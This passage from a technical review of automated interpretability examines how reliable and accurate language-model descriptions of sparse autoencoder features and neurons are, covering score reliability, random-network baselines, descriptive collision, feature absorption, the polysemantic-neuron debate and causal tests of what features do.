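| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first number in each cell is the ICC for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. Every metric was unreliable when the corpus or the draw changed. Rewording the description had little effect on any metric except fuzzing, whose scores changed even when the paraphrase was meant to keep the meaning.

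A feature may respond to different things in code and in encyclopedia articles, so low reliability across corpora doesn't necessarily mean the test is at fault. But simulation scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two general collections. The ten highest-scoring features on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than expected by chance.

SAE design accounted for at most 3% of the variance that the study attributed to the five factors, except for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15%. Corpus accounted for 23% to 60% and the random draw for 8% to 63%. If two papers use different corpora or a single draw each, a difference in their scores is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is better. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* similarly notes that automated scores rarely show statistically significant differences between designs. That could mean the designs are about equally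 interpretable, or the scores are too noisy to reveal a difference.

The figures for the random draw need some caution. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over about 240 features was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. With passages selected independently for each feature, averages over so many features should differ by only a few hundredths, so something that affected all the features at once probably changed between draws. The study also used a simulation prompt that called for one number per passage, not one per token, so its scores may be noisier than those of the original method. It tested only one scorer and one layer of each model, and van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the results hold for others.

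They also stress that they measured reliability (whether a test gives similar results when repeated), not validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). The counting rule would have a perfect ICC under rewording because it gives the same score however the description is worded, yet it measures nothing about the description. A clue present in every version of a test adds no variance, so a study of variance can't detect it. Stable scores still matter, because a score that changes with every draw can't support a judgment about a single feature. The researchers suggest repeating an evaluation with several random draws and distrusting it if the ICC is below 0.5.

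### Features from random networks

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, starts with random weights and has learned nothing about language before training on text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether fuzzing scores reflect this. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and scored the descriptions.

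In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a model with a single layer. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input with new random numbers every time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so they did depend on some kind of structure.

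That structure was probably the words themselves. A random network still converts the same token into the same starting numbers each time, and an SAE can learn to recognize them. To check this, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples. The entropy *H* is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. It increased from layer to layer in trained models, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. It stayed lower in random models, and only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions.

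Descriptions that score highly on a random network can still be true. If a feature fires only on the word "papers", then "the word 'papers'" is a faithful description of it, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may be describing a random network correctly, and they don't claim that SAEs fail on trained ones. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

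Some descriptions of features in random networks are close but wrong. One feature's three strongest examples contain "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the active token is always "Stark". The explainer described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The network's weights were random, so the idea of authority must have come from the explainer.

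In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. In one baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction throughout training. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training adjusted only the firing threshold and the decoder. For each of 200 features per SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly. It then used the description to try to tell 50 passages where the feature fired from 50 random passages where it didn't.

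An SAE with nearly fixed decoder directions had an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. This comes from a single training run, so the small difference means little. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the evaluation rather than a judgment on SAEs. The baselines did worse on some other measures, such as reconstruction of the model's activations, where fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons.

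The "random" baseline that scored 0.87 was not fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with something it has learned, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could also change the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. The descriptions are about when features fire, so the baseline with random encoder weights is more relevant. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The score therefore differed when the firing patterns were mostly random, though some of those patterns still got good descriptions.

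### Scoring a feature without describing it

A score can be low because the description is poor or because the feature has no pattern that anyone could describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that the usual procedure makes these two causes hard to separate. They adapted existing methods to measure a feature's interpretability directly, without writing a description first, and compared the results with human evaluations.

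A score computed without a description suits comparisons between SAEs, because a weak explainer can't lower it. It could also help locate a failure. If a feature scores well without a description but badly with one, the problem is probably the description. If both scores are low, a better explainer may not help.

The method can't test whether a particular description is true, because it doesn't use descriptions. The SAE feature that responds to "under someone's belt" would get the same score whether its label was "belt" or the full expression. A high score would suggest only that the feature has a pattern worth describing.

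## Features that share a description or have no exact one

Even a perfect explainer would produce some explanations that are close but not exact. There may be too few short phrases to tell millions of features apart, and some units may fire on a set of inputs that no short phrase describes.

### One description for many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labeled by hand for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. McCann calls this descriptive collision. Some of the most common labels were:

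| Label | Features | Places in the networks |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

A place is one component of one layer, such as its neurons' output. Formally, the collision cluster of a feature is the set of all features with the same label. Let $n_a$ be the number of features with label $a$, out of $N$ in all. The information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to, in bits, is

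$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to pick out one feature, and the second is the number still needed after reading its label. For example, if two of four features are labeled "dates", one "rivers" and one "tax law", picking one out takes 2 bits. The labels leave half a bit missing on average, so they supply 1.5 bits, or 75%. The experts' labels supplied 6.65 of the 9.5 bits needed, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

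McCann notes that features can collide, or share a description, even when every description is accurate. Under the strict definition, an accurate description covers all the inputs on which a feature fires and no others, so features can share one only if they fire on the same inputs.

Features in different parts of a network often fire on much the same inputs because the network passes information from layer to layer. For example, Boggust and colleagues found two features in different layers of Gemma 2 2B that both fire on the word "Advertisement". A shared label is harmless as long as it comes with the feature's location, and it can make such duplicates easy to spot.

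The ten "she" features are more worrying because they all come from one place. If they all fired on every "she", nine of them would add little, so each probably covers only some uses of the word. The label would then be too broad for most of them. The experts noticed such differences. Their notes on various "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific texts and several languages, and 39 of the 70 features with notes had a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". A longer description could have separated at least some of these features, but the labels averaged three words and left out these details.

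The 82.1% figure probably doesn't apply to whole dictionaries. The features came from a study of how models handle a few tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, which is why so many labels are about grammar. A random sample of the same size would cover more subjects, and fewer of its features would share a label, while in a dictionary of millions more would. The counts are also inconsistent. McCann gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, and removing the single duplicate the paper mentions leaves 746, not 722.

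### Two features called "dates"

The usual scores test one feature at a time, so they can fail to show that two features share a description. Suppose feature *f* fires on the dates of past events, feature *g* fires on deadlines, and both have the label "dates". In a collection of 100,000 passages, each feature fires on 100, with 20 in common. No other passages contain dates, so the label covers 180 passages and its precision for *f* is only 100/180, or 0.56.

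As in the "stop" example, random silent passages rarely expose the error. A detection test for *f* with 50 of them would include no deadline about 96% of the time, and a test for *g* would similarly tend to leave out past events. McCann proves an extreme case of this. If two features have the same description and fire on the same test passages, any score based only on the description and those firings must be the same for both. This is close to a tautology, but it shows that a score of 0.95 for "dates" can't tell us whether the label fits *f* better than it fits *g*.

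McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares a feature with its closest neighbors. To find them, the tester divides the number of passages on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. For *f* and *g* this is 20/180, or 0.11. The tester picks the *k* features with the highest values. For each neighbor *g*, the tester draws pairs of passages: $t^+$ activates *f* but not *g*, and $t^-$ activates *g* but not *f*. A judge model *J* reads only the description of *f* and estimates how likely *f* is to fire on each passage. The score is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order:

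$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac1k\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+,E(f))>J(t^-,E(f))\big]$$

With "dates" as the description, the judge has no basis for scoring "the treaty of 4 May 1821" above "payment is due by 3 March", so the score should be near 0.5 if ties count as half (they count as zero in the formula as written). With "dates of past events", the judge might give the first passage 0.9 and the second 0.2. If it orders nine pairs in ten correctly, the score is 0.9. Eight neighbors with four pairs each require 64 judgments, about as many as the 70 in EleutherAI's detection test.

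In effect, the method uses each neighbor to find hard negatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise count a description as better supported if it distinguishes its feature from similar ones. But McCann's score misses errors that involve no neighbor. If *f* fires on the dates of battles but not on birthdays, and no neighbor fires on birthdays either, the description "dates of past events" still gets the maximum score. McCann has not yet tried the score on real features.

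McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a description's detection score by the number of features that share it. For "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would fall to 0.009. This lowers scores as much for harmless sharing between layers as for real errors, and it counts only labels that match word for word, which free-text descriptions seldom do. When Boggust and colleagues had a common method describe the same feature from five different samples of text, it never wrote the same description twice. McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often as the experts' labels. That may be true of their meanings, but exact matching would detect almost none of these collisions.

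Some pairs of features are harder to distinguish. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series published by Anthropic, describes two learned features that become active when a model has to name the color of grass. The text that activates them most strongly is similar, and both promote similar words related to green, but they affect the model's behavior differently. If two such features fired on exactly the same text, no description of when they fire could distinguish them.

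### Splitting and absorption

Features are more likely to share a description when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have a single feature for dates where a larger one has separate features for past events and deadlines. If the explainer still writes "dates" for both, the labels omit a distinction that is present in the SAE.

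Absorption causes a different problem, because it leaves a hole in a general feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a feature for mathematics that stays silent on algebra because a more specialized algebra feature fires instead. The penalty that keeps SAE activations sparse encourages this. Suppose that the model represents an algebra passage as **m** + **a**, where **m** stands for mathematics, **a** for what is specific to algebra, and the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE with one feature for each needs two activations of 1, and pays a penalty of 2λ. But it could learn a combined direction for algebra:

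$$\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a}=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a}}{\sqrt2}$$

Now a single activation of √2 reconstructs the passage just as well, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra.

The exact description is now "mathematics except algebra", because on an algebra passage the model still represents mathematics, but through another feature. Kim and colleagues found a similar feature, which fires on words beginning with "sta" except "state". If ten specialized features each absorb a topic, the exact description needs ten exceptions, and an explainer told to be concise will leave them out. The exceptions may also be missing from the explainer's evidence, since the passages that would reveal them don't activate the feature. The description "mathematics" would be wrong about the unit but right about the property the unit was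 supposed to track, so the error comes as much from the SAE as from the explainer.

### Features that miss texts like their own

Tian and colleagues looked for such holes without using descriptions. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to the text that already activates it. This is the precision of an unwritten description of the visible pattern, meaning the share of texts with that pattern on which the feature fires.

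The researchers collected 15 activating examples of each feature from two million tokens of text, trimming each example to the active token and the ten tokens on either side. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. For a feature with examples about watermelons, the new texts might mention a sorbet recipe or an eating competition. The sensitivity score is the share of the ten new texts that activate the feature.

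The main experiment sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers dropped features that had too few examples or often stopped firing when the examples were cut short, which left 2,061. Most had high sensitivity, but some had low sensitivity despite high scores on an ordinary automated test. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on that test, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. Sensitivity and test score were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

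The new texts might have been bad imitations, so human raters compared them with the real examples without knowing which were which. Of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their features, the raters called 79% indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for real activating passages. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

Low sensitivity shows that the obvious description of these features is wrong, and rewording it wouldn't help. But they may still have a short, exact description that people overlook. For example, if all the examples share a word fragment, a rater who attends to their subject will accept a new text that lacks the fragment. The share of these features in the whole dictionary may also be higher than 6%, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that depend on distant context.

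The method helps separate errors in the description from problems with the feature itself. If texts written from the examples activate a feature but texts written from its description don't, the description is probably at fault. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this in early trials, where adding an automatically generated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Based on the samples they read, they attribute this to overly general descriptions.

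In other cases, the unit itself seems to be responsible. Puri and colleagues suggested that the finer distinctions in a larger dictionary are hard to put into words. But Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider dictionaries without using descriptions, across seven types of SAE, so wording can't fully explain the decline. Absorption might explain it, since a wider dictionary has more specialized features to take over from general ones, but the experiment didn't test for absorption directly.

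### What a stricter notation gains and loses

If vague language were the main problem, a more precise language should help. The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues are the most direct attempt to create one. The notation can specify both words and the context they appear in. For example, it can describe color words in political contexts, which covers "Green Party" but not "green apple".

Semantic regexes are more consistent than free-text descriptions. When the explainer saw different samples of the same feature's activating text, it wrote an identical semantic regex 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and zero for two common free-text methods.

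People also understood the stricter descriptions, semantic regexes, at least as well as free-text ones. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features and asked them to write, for each feature, three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. The experts did as well or better with semantic regexes on nine of the 12 features. One feature fires on forms of "expected to", but its free-text description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. This misled one participant, whose near miss merely mentioned the phrase but activated the feature strongly.

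A short semantic regex can leave out details that matter. One feature fires on days of the week, mostly within full sentences. Its semantic regex led many people to write a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly, while the wordier description prompted longer phrases that worked better. Another feature fires on famous musicians' names, such as "Taylor Swift". The semantic regex describes this feature only as "musician", which wrongly suggests that "guitarist" should activate it too.

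A stricter notation also can't provide a short description for a unit that has none. It can describe a simple polysemantic feature as "clothing, or Ernest", but for a more mixed one the explainer produced a long string of alternatives, including "by", "last", "then" and punctuation marks. Boggust and colleagues say that their notation doesn't solve polysemanticity. A long list of alternatives does at least show the problem, which a vague phrase such as "function words in various contexts" might hide.

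Consistency could make collisions more common. An explainer that has fewer ways to say the same thing is more likely to give identical descriptions to identical features, but also to features that differ slightly. Both "dates" features could easily be described as "field: date". Boggust and colleagues measured how often one feature gets the same description twice, but not how often two different features share one.

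### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

An explanation has to be a list, such as "clothing, or Ernest", only if the unit's triggers have nothing in common. The best-known example of such a unit is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper, cites this neuron as a reason not to treat neurons as the basic units of a network. Anthropic (2022) had already reported, in a study of superposition, that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match a clean property of the input.

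In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper on explaining neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay gives different kinds of examples, which don't all support the same conclusion about descriptions.

The cat-and-car neuron is the simplest example. According to a news article, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now believes that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, "cats and cars" is a near miss, because it names two things that often contain the shape. This is easy to test, since the neuron should respond to a plain V but not to a picture of a car without one.

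Another neuron, in a language model, responds to the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. Cammarata writes that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool for judging context missed this because it used only the preceding text, and a longer excerpt would have revealed the connection.

A third neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and believes that it explains most of the remaining cases. The history shows why the triggers belong together, but an exact description still has to list them. "Words containing 'iy'" would miss the full phrase, and nobody who knew only the first stage could have predicted the last one.

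Cammarata's main estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activations, and each sign counts as a pole. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many of the 90% would fail a strict test of firing on all and only the inputs that a short phrase covers, because they often have "small related offshoots". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations to include. For example, the Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

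Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reached a similar but more qualified conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons in one model have a single dominant role, but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in roughly the top or bottom 3%. That would make it safer to ignore weak activations than Oikarinen and Weng's results for an image classifier suggest. The two studies used different kinds of network and different measures, so both could be right.

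*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, provided independent support. The study looked at what each neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both. The automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

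The disagreement is therefore partly about which vocabulary to use. A list of topics makes the John neuron look polysemantic, while the phrase "places where 'John' is a likely next word" may cover both triggers. But the 1% figure measures what neurons contribute, so it doesn't show that such a phrase would correctly predict when they fire. For example, the John neuron might not fire before "John Lennon", in which case the phrase would be too broad.

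### The case against clean neurons

Critics doubt that selected examples and preliminary audits can support such a broad claim. The same news article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. The blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues also remain a striking result in favor of SAEs. Cammarata replies that Bricken's team studied a small, one-layer model, and that both the models and the tools have since improved.

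Even when neurons have clean descriptions, there may be too many of them to give a short account of what a model is doing. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models. On each token, they kept only the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and counted how many they needed to keep the model's prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons.

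By comparison, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. That dictionary covered only one point in the model and reconstructed the activations there imperfectly, so the comparison favors SAEs. Explaining one behavior may also take far fewer neurons than preserving all of the model's predictions. The group has not yet tested whether 90% of neuron poles have one main function, but plans to.

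Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A neuron can evidently have a readable role without matching the category an auditor cares about.

The argument also tends to merge the claim that neurons are polysemantic with the claim that networks use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the first can be true without the second. For example, a network with two neurons could represent one property by the activations (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both properties, so each looks mixed. But there are no more properties than neurons, and the two directions are perpendicular, so the properties don't interfere with each other. Even if Cammarata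 is right that superposition doesn't explain the old examples, individual neurons could still lack short descriptions.

Superposition may also be common in one part of a network and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. This is partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and partly because there is more need to compress information in the residual stream. On this view, researchers could often describe neurons directly, but would still need an SAE or a similar tool for the residual stream, and would have to deal with any features that it split or absorbed.

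## Whether the description names what the feature does in the network

A description can be right about when a unit fires but wrong about what the unit does. For example, the John neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John", but the automatic description of its firing doesn't mention this. Researchers therefore separate what a unit encodes from what the network uses it for. A unit encodes a property if its activation reveals whether the property is present. The network uses the unit for that property only if changing the activation also changes behavior that depends on the property. Similarly, a wall thermometer and a thermostat both measure a room's temperature, but only the thermostat controls the heating, and you couldn't identify it from the readings alone.

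### Swapping a neuron's activation

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons for the concepts in GPT-4's descriptions of them. The test is an interchange intervention, which runs the model on one text while giving a neuron the activation it had on another.

Suppose a neuron's description is "years". The test needs a task whose answer depends on the year and which the model always solves, because otherwise a wrong answer could be the model's own mistake. The prompt "The year after Y is" has Y + 1 as its answer. The researchers first run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and leave everything else alone. If the neuron carries the year to the answer, the model should now say 2001. If it still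 says 2024, the neuron doesn't play that role in this task. The general condition is

$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here *s* is the text that supplies the activation, *b* is the text that receives it, and τ extracts the model's answer. The score is the share of text pairs that meet the condition. Success on a single task is strong evidence for the description, but failure might only mean that the researchers picked the wrong task.

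The year prompt only illustrates the test. In the experiments, the researchers applied it to groups of neurons, using concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations that cover about 80,000 descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers and naming capitals. For each concept, they swapped the neurons that GPT-4 had most confidently described with it. They compared these neurons with equally large groups of random neurons, and with neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words.

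On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description did no better than random ones. Only those described as responding to numbers did better, and they still did far worse than the neurons chosen by activation. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

A single neuron may be too small a unit for such a test. If the network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, swapping one leaves the others unchanged. The results support this. Swapping all the neurons in the first layer had a strong effect, and the 1,280 neurons (a fifth of the layer) that best tracked the relevant words accounted for about 80% of it. The researchers conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for studying causal effects.

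This reply explains why no single neuron passed, but not why groups chosen by description did much worse than groups of the same size chosen by activation. The layers contained more influential neurons that choosing by description missed. The comparison somewhat favors the activation method, which used the test inputs to choose its neurons. The descriptions may also have failed partly because they were inaccurate about when neurons fire, since even the highest-confidence descriptions had low precision and recall.

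### Describing a feature by its output

If descriptions based on firing miss the effect, an explainer could work from the effect instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* proposes two ways to do this. The first, vocabulary projection, takes the direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ that the feature adds to the model's activations and computes which tokens it favors:

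$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description.

The second method, token change, uses steering. The researchers hold the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 short random passages, then give the explainer the tokens whose scores change most on average. Vocabulary projection takes a single matrix multiplication but skips all the layers between the feature and the output. Token change includes those layers and still takes very little computation.

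The text that activates a feature can differ in topic from the text the feature promotes. For example, one feature fires mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a description of "business competition" or "war" alone would not convey.

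The researchers scored descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five activate it more on average. In the output test, the model containing the feature continues prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplify that feature, and again for each of two random features. A judge reads the three sets of texts and picks the one that matches the description, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

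Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests, but the best methods still passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream, and 45% to 50% of the time for features and neurons in the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons.

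Both tests are too lenient to catch many slightly wrong descriptions. The label "belt" could pass the input test if just one of the five sentences contained "under his belt". The output test compares the feature with random features, so the label "conflict" might pass as easily as "war". The results more strongly suggest that the two kinds of description contain different information than that either kind is exact.

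To see how they differ, the researchers read both descriptions of 100 features in Gemma 2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was more general, and for another 23% the two described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. One feature in this last group fired on references to political events, while its output description was about days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

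Output descriptions can also help find text that activates a feature. The researchers took features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of these features in the residual stream, but only 9% in the MLP layers. The researchers tried well over a thousand prompts per feature, so some of the successes may owe more to the number of attempts than to the descriptions.

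### Four measures of the same description

FADE, the framework of Puri and colleagues, scores firing and effect separately. They applied it to about 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Question | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do passages written from the description activate the unit more than random passages? | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | Do real passages that express the concept activate it more than those that don't? | 0.74 | 0.78 |
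| Purity | Are the strongest activations on passages that express the concept? | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the activation make the model write more about the concept? | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Clarity and responsiveness are both calculated from the chance that a passage with the concept has a higher activation than one without it. If that chance is *p*, the score is |2*p* − 1|, so a chance of 0.5 gives a score of 0 and a chance of 0.9 gives 0.8. Purity is average precision, which falls when passages without the concept are among those with the strongest activations.

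To measure faithfulness, which in FADE concerns only effects on the output, the researchers set the unit to several strengths, have the model continue random passages, and count how many continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share when the unit is set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

For example, if the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the unit at zero and in 25% at the best strength, the score is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17. This is close to the average for SAE features.

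The gap between neurons and SAE features may partly reflect differences in how the researchers changed their activations. They multiplied a neuron's activation on the current text, so a nearly inactive neuron stayed nearly inactive. For an SAE feature, they used multiples of its highest activation anywhere in the data, which is a much stronger intervention. Puri and colleagues add that the measure is poorly suited to neurons that suppress a concept and doesn't check whether the altered text still makes sense.

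Giving the explainer more activating passages barely changed faithfulness. Descriptions based on vocabulary projection were more faithful than those based on activating passages (0.29 versus 0.21) but less clear (0.38 versus 0.57).

### What a feature reads and what it writes

An SAE feature's encoder weights determine what it responds to, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the model's activations, so the two can differ. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined both without using any text. They compared the encoder weights with the model's representation of each input token, and the decoder direction with each output token. A feature counted as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group and its influence was concentrated on few tokens.

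On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed the output-side criteria. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspection. One criterion also favors tokens with similar spelling, so a feature that promotes "red", "blue" and "green" might fail. Some of the features that failed may therefore have a clear meaning.

In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first layers matched input tokens, but almost none matched output tokens. By the last layer, more than half matched output tokens. A description would therefore reveal little if it relied on output tokens for early features or input tokens for late ones.

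Other features matter because they affect attention, the mechanism by which each token collects information from earlier tokens. A feature can change which earlier tokens a token draws on, or how much later tokens draw on it. For example, a feature labeled "quotation marks" might cause the next layer to attend to the speaker's name. The label would correctly describe when the feature fires but omit this effect.

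Liu and Deng checked these predictions by removing features. Removing a feature they had classed as semantic changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of equal size in the same place. Removing a feature predicted to direct a token's attention changed that attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. The weights thus predict real effects, but they yield lists of tokens and attention patterns that someone still has to put into words.

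A single list of tokens may not adequately describe a feature's effect, even when the feature strongly affects the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the token scores changed. In three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, few features changed token scores in the same direction every time.

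One paper distinguishes value-like features, which are tied to stable information such as which country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which support an operation. In one task, the model sees a random string of words followed by "enlarged", and has to write "enlarged" when the string appears again. A feature that helps with copying would promote "enlarged" here and a different word in the next prompt. A list of promoted words would not describe this feature, but "helps copy the word that followed last time" might. Value-like features had more regular effects, although these still usually spanned several directions.

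### Why more data on firing can't settle the question

Researchers often choose features for steering by how closely their activations track a behavior. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that such evidence generally can't determine what an intervention would do. Their simplest example has two activations that are always equal, $(X,X)$, and an output that depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect, and the data can't show this because the two activations never differ.

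The general proof uses the same idea. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for activations $x$, let $c$ be one observed set of activations, and let $\zeta$ be a direction perpendicular to all the differences between observed activations. Now consider a second model:

$$F'(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-c)$$

The added term is zero on every observed input, so the two models give identical outputs on those inputs. But if an edit changes the activations by $\Delta$, its effects on the two outputs differ by $\Delta\cdot\zeta$. In the two-activation example, $F(x)=x_2$ and $\zeta=(1,-1)$ give $F'(x)=x_1$, so changing only the first activation changes the output of $F'$ but not of $F$. Detection and fuzzing scores are open to the same objection, since they don't use the model's output.

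The missing information is available to anyone with access to the model. Its gradient $\nabla F$ gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation, so the effect of a small edit, averaged over prompts, is approximately

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\cdot\nabla F\big]$$

Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models. When removing a single feature had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect 91% to 97% of the time. A linear formula fitted to the features' activations predicted it only 17% to 35% of the time. The formula scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The formula read only the last token, and in three of the models it missed the effects of about a third of the selected features, nearly always because those features fired only on earlier tokens.

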